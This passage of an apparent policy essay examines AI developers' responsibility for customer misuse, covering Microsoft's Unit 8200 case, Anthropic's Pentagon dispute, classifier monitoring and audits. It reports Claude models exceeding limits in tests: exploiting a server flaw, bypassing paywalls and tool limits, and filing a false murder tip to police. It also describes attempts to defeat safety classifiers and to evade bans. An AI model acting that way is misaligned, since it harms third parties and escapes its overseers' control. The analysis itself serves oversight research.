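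The letter names the army and the integrator, so the developer can no longer claim to know only that some customers misuse its models. One letter may not prove that the attacks were unlawful. But if the developer confirms the letter's account and keeps answering the software's requests, a court could more easily infer that it was knowingly helping.

Courts also look at what the helper knew at the time it gave the help. If the army already runs its own copy, the letter cannot make the original sale culpable. But if the developer supplies an update after receiving the letter, it would be giving new help with knowledge.

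The relatives would still struggle to find an American law to sue under. *Cisco* rules out a claim for aiding war crimes under the Alien Tort Statute. The Anti-Terrorism Act covers American victims of attacks involving designated terrorist organisations, and few armies are designated. The relatives might try a state's ordinary law on aiding and abetting. The developer's executives could face a greater risk from a European prosecutor with jurisdiction over them, particularly one who needed to prove only that they understood what the army was doing and continued to supply it.

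## Two companies that restricted military customers

Companies sometimes restrict a military customer even when no court or statute requires it. In 2025 Microsoft cut off services to part of the Israeli military, but only after journalists had found misuse. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model for two purposes, and the Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain. Both companies based their restrictions on their own terms of supply.

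### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft mainly sells the Israeli military cloud services. Its Azure platform offers storage, computing power and AI tools for tasks such as transcription and translation, and Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models. In early 2025, The Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the military had come to rely heavily on these services during the war in Gaza. The Associated Press found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

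After some of its employees protested, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025 the company announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or had broken its terms of service. Microsoft admitted in the same statement that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened on the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies ran.

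Those gaps made the finding weak evidence that nothing was wrong. But they don't explain what Microsoft missed, because the activity that later led it to act was happening in its own data centres.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's eavesdropping agency, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the material was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft said its terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the report, it announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

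On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry. It continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel and kept its wider business with the military.

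The second review examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The reviewers did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its reporters had used outside sources with information Microsoft could not access.

Microsoft presumably held many of the same records in May. By August it also had an allegation that named the unit, the product, the country and the purpose. The case supports the Global Network Initiative's point that companies can investigate specific allegations much more easily than general ones. It also suggests that a supplier can confirm a lot without reading a customer's data. But the records probably wouldn't have raised suspicion by themselves, since a large storage bill in the Netherlands could equally come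 from an archive of satellite images.

Interviews with staff can also be unreliable, because an employee who has spent years looking after a customer may not want to be responsible for losing it. The Guardian reported in August that Microsoft executives worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew of Unit 8200's work.

Microsoft's action also came late. According to The Guardian, the system had been running since 2022, and Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had leverage, as the UN Guiding Principles use the term, but its customer could apparently move the data elsewhere before Microsoft used that leverage.

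### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, began over the terms of a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account and relies largely on undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its ordinary usage policy and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify and strike a target by itself.

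The Pentagon accepted this for a long time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

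Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. A developer usually knows its product better than its customer does, but it has no special authority to judge whether the law is adequate.

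Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic missed the deadline, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous and essential to national security.

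Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two designations, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which define the term differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

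In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and the wider orders in March. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on most of the claims. She held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

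Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment that called it an unacceptable threat. His email to Amodei the day after Hegseth made the designation was particularly awkward evidence for the government, because he wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The Washington court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. He also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential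 contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

The majority did not require a bad motive. The statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The majority also did not think Hegseth had to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before deciding to break with Anthropic completely.

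Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore requires deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

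The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the facts. The Washington majority said it did not disagree with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But she found that officials were retaliating for speech, while the majority thought they acted over a refused contract term. Henderson's reading of the statute seems more natural for a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law when it could have repeated "adversary".

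On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government had appealed against Judge Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

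### No kill switch, but a new version to train

Anthropic told the Washington court that it has no "kill switch" for models in classified systems, and its evidence in San Francisco explains why. Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it has no part in running it. The installed model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot read the requests, alter the model or shut it down, and can only offer a newly trained version to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each version before anyone uses it.

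Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block requests. The two prohibitions therefore depended on the customer choosing to follow them. If an official had used Claude to search Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report, as Microsoft did.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then told Judge Lin that access to the installed model was not the Pentagon's real concern.

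The Washington majority accepted that narrower argument. In response to Anthropic's point about the kill switch, it noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. It said the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", because an army that stayed with an old model would soon fall behind.

Both sides have a point, because they are describing different moments. Anthropic can't see or stop anything while a version is in use, but it decides beforehand what the next version will refuse. Unwanted refusals do happen. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

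But every developer has the same power over its next model, and in San Francisco the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Training alone therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors. Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term is the more plausible explanation, though Michael's memorandum also gave other reasons, including the company's statements to the press.

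### A question to a contractor

Michael also faulted Anthropic in the memorandum, writing that during active military operations its leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the company's existing terms clearly permitted. He later explained that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a company supplying operational software to the Pentagon. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the Washington court identified the supplier as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026.

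The two sides disagree about what the comment meant. It made Michael worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation.

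Judge Lin thought one question was weak grounds for fearing sabotage. The Washington majority gave the episode more weight, treating it as part of a dispute over whether the terms allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way.

A developer that cannot see how an army uses its model has few ways to find out other than asking an intermediary, which is about the mildest form of investigation there is. If officials can treat such a question as evidence of a security risk, developers will have a reason not to ask. The government would reply that a supplier with doubts should raise them before an operation, and with the Pentagon itself. That is reasonable, but a supplier outside the classified network may not hear of an operation until it is over.

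### Who decides what is lawful

The government's case does not depend on showing that Anthropic was malicious. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it means no harm.

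This is a serious argument. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a president. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. By Michael's account, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. No army would want to make that call during an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

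The principle of democratic control of the military supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which Anthropic has never disputed. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Amodei had also offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. The principle gives less support to the claim that a company endangers national security by declining a contract term.

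"Any lawful use" also leaves the user to judge what is lawful, at least until a court or Congress intervenes, which they may never be able to do if the operation is classified. A supplier's prohibition is a poor substitute for their oversight, but it can prompt a dispute that would otherwise not take place.

The Pentagon does expect developers to take some responsibility for misuse. In June 2026 its technology chief said that developers must safeguard their models against exploitation. This is consistent with its position against Anthropic if it means exploitation by foreign spies, criminals and other outsiders, and not the Pentagon's own use. But the technical work overlaps, because a developer has to train a model to refuse certain requests before it can refuse them from a spy.

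### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term barring intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

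OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition because it largely follows existing rules. It could permit more if the Pentagon changed its policy to require less human control. OpenAI relied instead on its cloud-only arrangement and its own safety software. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

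The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google reached an agreement for classified work in April 2026 and that the agreement allows any lawful government purpose. In the contract, the parties also say they do not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of intended use may help in an argument with a customer, but it would be much harder to enforce than a prohibition.

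If OpenAI's arrangement works as the company describes, OpenAI can see and block more of the Pentagon's use than Anthropic could, because it can run safety software on the live system rather than only train the next version. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI and excluded Anthropic, whose terms were stricter. This suggests that officials cared more about who had the final say under the contract than about what a developer could do to the model.

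### How much two cases can show

These two cases are known because the disputes became public. Outsiders cannot count the times a company privately decided to close a military account or keep it open, so these cases do not show how often developers find misuse by armed forces or how often they act on it.

The two cases also involve different kinds of supervision. Microsoft investigated a report of misuse and suspended services. Anthropic set terms in advance, and neither court found that the Pentagon had used Claude for either prohibited purpose. Neither company discovered misuse by monitoring. No public evidence shows that Microsoft's decision ended the surveillance, since Unit 8200 had already moved its recordings.

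The customer's nationality probably contributed a great deal to the different outcomes. Microsoft restricted a foreign military unit, while Anthropic opposed its own government, which had far more ways to retaliate. But Microsoft is also a much larger company, acted after a detailed exposé, and did not challenge its customer's general policy. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

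The developer in the hypothetical case could follow the example of Microsoft's second review. After receiving the journalist's letter, it could check the integrator's bills, request volume, and correspondence with the sales staff without reading any targeting data. If the army ran its own copy, the developer would be in Anthropic's position, with little to examine except its dealings with the integrator. If the developer questioned the integrator, the army's government might hear about it.

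### When the deployer is a state

Unlike any other deployer, a state can turn its objection to a supplier's conditions into a legal finding against the supplier. Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon may exclude a developer from its systems, and from its contractors' work on those systems, if the developer's restrictions might prevent the Pentagon from using a product. This applies even if the developer has been honest about the restrictions.

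The ruling concerned terms and training, but its reasoning would cover account suspension at least as easily. A developer that reserves the right to close a military account for misuse keeps the power to deny the product's function, and the majority considered good intentions irrelevant. Monitoring alone is less clearly covered, because watching a system does not disrupt it. However, the definition also mentions manipulating a product so as to "surveil" its use, so a developer that built in a way to read the Pentagon's requests without permission would still be at risk.

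The 2018 law governs only federal purchasing, so it does not stop a developer from selling to everyone else. Judge Lin also set aside Hegseth's attempt to make military contractors boycott Anthropic altogether. But the threat alone is expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Microsoft and Anthropic were both enforcing their own rules, which a government can treat as a supplier's preferences. American law currently gives a developer no duty to cite in its defense when the customer is the US military. If Congress required developers to supervise their customers and suspend any that used their models for unlawful attacks, a developer could tell the Pentagon that it was obeying the law, and officials would find it harder to call its compliance a security risk.

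## What developers can detect, and where they cannot see

A law requiring developers to supervise their customers would achieve little if developers could not recognise misuse. Developers find fraud, hacking, covert surveillance and weapons development by monitoring the requests that reach their own servers, although Microsoft learned from journalists how Unit 8200 was using its cloud. How much they find depends on how customers access the model and whether the misuse shows in the text.

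### How monitoring works on a developer's own servers

Monitoring begins with identity checks. A developer can ask a business for its registered name, address and payment details, and compare them with sanctions lists and with accounts it has already closed. Individuals usually have to provide much less, although in 2026 Anthropic was rolling out identity verification "for a few use cases", according to the help page copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Even a verified name does not prove who is sending the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month on access keys stolen from other customers, so the records attributed the requests to those customers.

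Classifiers then score the requests and the model's answers for signs of forbidden content. Checking everything with a large model would be slow and expensive, so a small classifier usually screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. *Exstill* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, in which fast classifiers flag content for a slower reasoning model to assess. That assessment sometimes runs separately from the conversation to avoid delays. A check that finishes after the answer is sent cannot block it, but can still lead the developer to review the account.

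Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Developers can look for it with aggregate analysis, which limits how much of those conversations people read. Software summarises each conversation, removes names and groups similar conversations. Analysts then see a description of each group and its size. This can reveal thousands of nearly identical romantic messages, for example. But if the system hides small groups to protect privacy, analysts will miss a single customer doing something unusual.

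When the alarms point to a particular account, investigators review the whole account. They can compare requests sent weeks apart, look at payments and check for links to other accounts. Investigations can also start without a classifier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that leads also come from partners and public sources, and the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside automated detection. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

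The developer can then warn the customer, suspend the account or close it. It may also refer the case to the authorities or to other developers, and referral is at issue in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Referral is easiest for child sexual abuse material, because it is illegal whatever the sender's purpose. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Software produced 12,614 of them by matching files against known images.

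### Error rates and running costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements for its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the model's safeguards, the first version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill*. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

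*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested designs that need less computing. One had two stages, the first of which sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the system's computing because it had to examine everything. The final design replaced that stage with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. In a silent run on real traffic, this design flagged 0.05% of exchanges. *Exstill* puts the extra computing at roughly 1%.

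Cunningham and colleagues also invited testers to try to defeat the classifiers. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries, and five in the two-stage system in 569,000. They spent more than 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the two-stage system, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

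These are good results, but they come from Anthropic's own researchers and concern a few subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. We can infer little from them about how well a classifier would recognise an insurer cheating its customers. The 0.05% rate also comes from ordinary traffic. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a different safeguard and found that its false alarms depended on how difficult the harmless requests were. The customers a supervisor would most want to watch, such as a toxicology laboratory or a defence ministry, would probably set off far more false alarms than a bakery.

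### A hypothetical day of requests

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests a day and one in a million is misuse, which makes 100 bad requests. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests would raise 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

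The share of alarms that are real is

(s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of requests that are misuse, s is the proportion of misuse that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. When misuse is this rare, reducing f helps far more than increasing s. A perfect catch rate would add only five true alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

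A second review that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave about 86 true and 1,000 false, so about one in 13 would be real. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each alarm, checking the day's alarms would take about 270 hours, or a full working day for 34 people. The two stages together would miss about 14 of the 100 bad requests.

Those numbers may be tolerable if the developer then looks more closely at the accounts left on the list, but not if it suspends them all, because that would cut off about 12 harmless customers for each guilty one.

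The example treats each request separately, which can make misuse look harder to detect than it is. If all 100 bad requests came from one small company, its account would set off about 95 alarms in a day. A harmless account that sent 10,000 requests would set off about ten. But the bad requests might instead come through an integrator that sends five million requests a day for thousands of clients. The integrator would already set off about 5,000 false alarms a day, and that number would typically vary by about 70 from day to day by chance, so an extra 95 could easily go unnoticed.

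The incidents a developer searches for can be very rare. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models under test had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. An intention to defraud may be harder to detect, because it may not leave a technical trace that software can search for, as contact with the internet can.

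### What developers have found

Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025. The increase is a poor measure of misuse because the 2026 figure covers accounts banned for breaking any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, and because one operator can create thousands of fake accounts. The figures also do not separate businesses from individuals.

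In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, or roughly 11%, compared with about 3% a year earlier. Most banned users never appealed, so the true rate of wrongful bans could be higher or lower. Still, 42,000 is a lot of people and companies to cut off by mistake in six months, and a legal duty to suspend customers quickly would probably increase the number.

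Developers' threat reports, which describe misuse they have stopped, are more informative. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several involving organisations that had built Claude into a product or used it to build one. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on those apps talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", so Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by looking at the operation as a whole.

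Anthropic caught another deployer much earlier, while the work was still a pilot. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the system's later stages against real targets.

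Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering but didn't affect the platform, because it ran on local equipment with a different model.

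OpenAI's reports describe similar problems. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams and covert influence operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people behind such schemes increasingly appeared to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same title added that their activity is "seldom limited to one platform". A developer may therefore see only the translation work for a fraud planned on a competitor's model. Sharing information between developers helps, as the Kenyan case showed, but more companies then learn about a customer who may be innocent.

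All these reports count only the misuse that developers found, so a rise in cases could mean more misuse or better searching. They also cover only some of the cases found. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it called "just a subset" of the accounts it banned in that period. It chose accounts it knew enough about to analyse, which probably leaves out the people who hid their work best.

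The reports do contain some evidence of failure. In one operation linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. In another case, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that served virus researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, but they were back within days. A developer could estimate its failures more systematically by having testers imitate different kinds of misuse and counting how many it caught, as Anthropic does for its weapons classifiers.

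### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

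One of the forms was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. On 18 July Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about the case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in the week of its report. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), though the dates in Fortune's account put the delay at more than eleven weeks.

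This was an accident, and no customer was involved. But Anthropic was in effect its own deployer, since it had set the task, and no customer's privacy or military secrecy restricted its monitoring. If a developer can take that long to detect and report an action in its own tests, lawmakers should not assume that it will notice a customer's misconduct within days.

### What each access route allows

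The further a developer is from the person using its model, the less it can see. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep the customer's requests or the model's answers. It may still run automated checks as each request passes through, but investigators cannot read past traffic. The platform for virus researchers used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through that service after Anthropic had banned the operators.

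| Access route | What the developer sees | What it can stop | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers, with records | Requests, answers, account and payment details | A request, an account or a whole organisation | What the account sent and received, while the records last |
| Own servers, zero retention | Account details and volume; content only in passing | The same | Who had an account and how heavily they used it |
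| Another company's cloud | Whatever the cloud contract allows, which may exclude all content | Supply of the model, or one customer with the cloud company's help | What the cloud company discloses |
| Through an integrator | The integrator's traffic, often without its clients' names | The integrator as a whole, or one client with its help | That the integrator sent the requests |
| Isolated installation | Nothing during use | Updates and new versions | Which version it delivered, and on what terms |
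| Open weights | Nothing, unless a user reports back | Future releases only | That it published the model |

One deployment can combine several of these routes. An integrator might rent the model through a cloud company under a zero-retention contract and serve a client whose name it keeps confidential. Each arrangement may have a good commercial reason, but together they can prevent anyone from connecting a harmful request with the organisation that made it.

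The developer's power to stop misuse also becomes less precise. On its own servers it can close one account, but cutting off an integrator that serves 500 hospitals and one dishonest clinic would harm the hospitals too, so it has good reason to hesitate. The integrator could cut off just the clinic. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that whoever controls the monitoring owes users a duty of care, and that companies which share the control share the duty. The argument concerns people who rely on AI assistants, not strangers harmed by someone else's use, but applied to deployers it would sensibly make the integrator responsible for telling honest clients from dishonest ones.

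On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic is limited to what the table lists for an isolated installation. A developer that releases a model's weights openly can still watch code repositories and social media, as the EU Code of Practice suggests. This might reveal that someone had adapted the model for fraud, but it would hardly ever reveal a private company using an unmodified copy.

### When the text does not show whether the act is lawful

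Even if a developer could read all of a customer's requests, in many cases it could not tell whether the customer was using the model lawfully. Suppose an army asks a model to rank twelve people for attack. The army may lawfully attack enemy soldiers, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, but it may not attack the soldiers' relatives or employers. The request may describe all twelve as fighters, but checking that would require drone footage, informers' reports and intercepted calls that the model may never receive. An accurate list can also lead to an unlawful attack, for instance if a commander bombs a crowded wedding to kill one man on the list.

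In 2026 Anthropic banned a user it linked to Chinese military research. The user had built software that ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts, and had set its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The laws of war generally allow armies to attack such targets, so the list alone would not prove a plan to violate those laws. Anthropic could ban the user without deciding that question, because its terms forbid using Claude to develop weapons and it does not serve China.

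A developer can therefore enforce its own terms more easily than it can enforce the law. If a statute required it to suspend customers for *unlawful* use, it would have to judge facts it cannot see. A duty to suspend customers for breaking its usage policy would depend on facts that are easier to establish, but the developer could reduce that duty by writing a weaker policy.

Other kinds of misuse raise the same difficulty. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for government and defence customers while hiding who would receive them. Each of his supplier searches and requests for quotes looked ordinary. In biology, the same experiment may help to make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical fields. It also concluded that developers should offer the most capable biology tools only to vetted users, which would shift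 effort from monitoring to screening.

Sometimes the text of a request reveals a great deal. According to Anthropic, the consultant in Mali asked for a warrant requirement to be removed from the part of the platform that wrote intelligence files on phone users. Requests to build a system can reveal more than the data that later passes through it, because an engineer has to explain what the system should do. A developer with limited time might learn more about a security agency from its programming work than from its translations.

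### Privacy, trade secrets and state secrets

A deployer's requests often contain information about people who have never heard of the developer, such as a hospital's patients. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days. When Anthropic investigated, it found sensitive information about those customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. The investigation was justified, but it exposed their information to another company.

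Governments can also obtain stored records. Anthropic believes an agency seeking a customer's data should ask the customer directly "where possible". This is sensible, but a court can still order the developer to disclose the data, as the judge did with the Tumbler Ridge conversations. A developer that keeps every request for five years to catch criminals also creates an archive that a future government might use against journalists or dissidents.

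Monitoring also raises a more ordinary concern about trade secrets. An integrator's instructions to the model may be the most valuable part of its product, and the developer may sell a competing product. The contract can restrict monitoring staff to safety work and bar product teams from seeing the records, but the integrator can do little to check that the developer complies.

State secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. A government can give a domestic developer's staff security clearances, as in OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon. It will be much less willing to let a foreign company read its military's requests, especially if that company must obey another government's orders. Requiring every developer to monitor military customers would probably push many armies towards open-weight models, whose use developers could not monitor.

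These objections are strongest against keeping all requests and letting people read them. They are much weaker against an automated scan that keeps nothing from harmless exchanges, and weaker still against investigating one account after a credible complaint. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology tools requires at least some data retention. The company has a commercial interest in how its safeguards are judged, but its experience with the zero-retention platform supports the argument. A reasonable compromise would be to retain data for the riskiest capabilities but not for most office work.

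### Partial substitutes for direct monitoring

If the developer cannot watch a customer, the customer can keep its own records. A hospital or ministry, for example, can store every request on its own premises and open the log only for an agreed investigation. To make later tampering detectable, it can regularly give an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents but reveals nothing about the requests. The outsider can then check that nobody has changed the log since, but not that the customer recorded everything.

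An independent auditor can then examine the records. In a classified setting, the auditor could hold a security clearance and tell the developer only whether the army had kept to the terms. Random sampling is likely to catch common misuse but miss rare misuse. If 1% of a customer's requests broke the terms, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If the rate were one in a million, as in the hypothetical example, even a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance. Both figures assume that the log is complete and that the auditor recognises any violation in the sample. Auditors are therefore most useful when they have a specific allegation to check.

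Attestations take two forms. In the first, an officer of the deployer signs a statement about who uses the model and for what, much like an end-user certificate in the arms trade. A dishonest officer can sign a false statement, but doing so gives the developer clear grounds to end the contract and may expose the officer to a fraud claim. In the second, hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which software is running. This could confirm that an isolated installation still uses the approved version with its safeguards in place, but it can't show why the army is using it.

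Incident reports require fewer resources. Williams and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require firms that modify a model to report risks and incidents, partly because the original developer is unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification. A hospital that discovers dangerous errors has good reason to report them, but a company that uses a model to defraud its customers doesn't, so any reporting system also needs to accept reports from employees, victims and journalists. Microsoft's second review, for instance, began with a report by journalists.

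None of these methods works well against a capable and dishonest state that controls both the hardware and the logs. They are more promising with companies, because employees may talk, a company wants to renew its contracts, and courts can order it to produce records.

### Checking the journalist's letter

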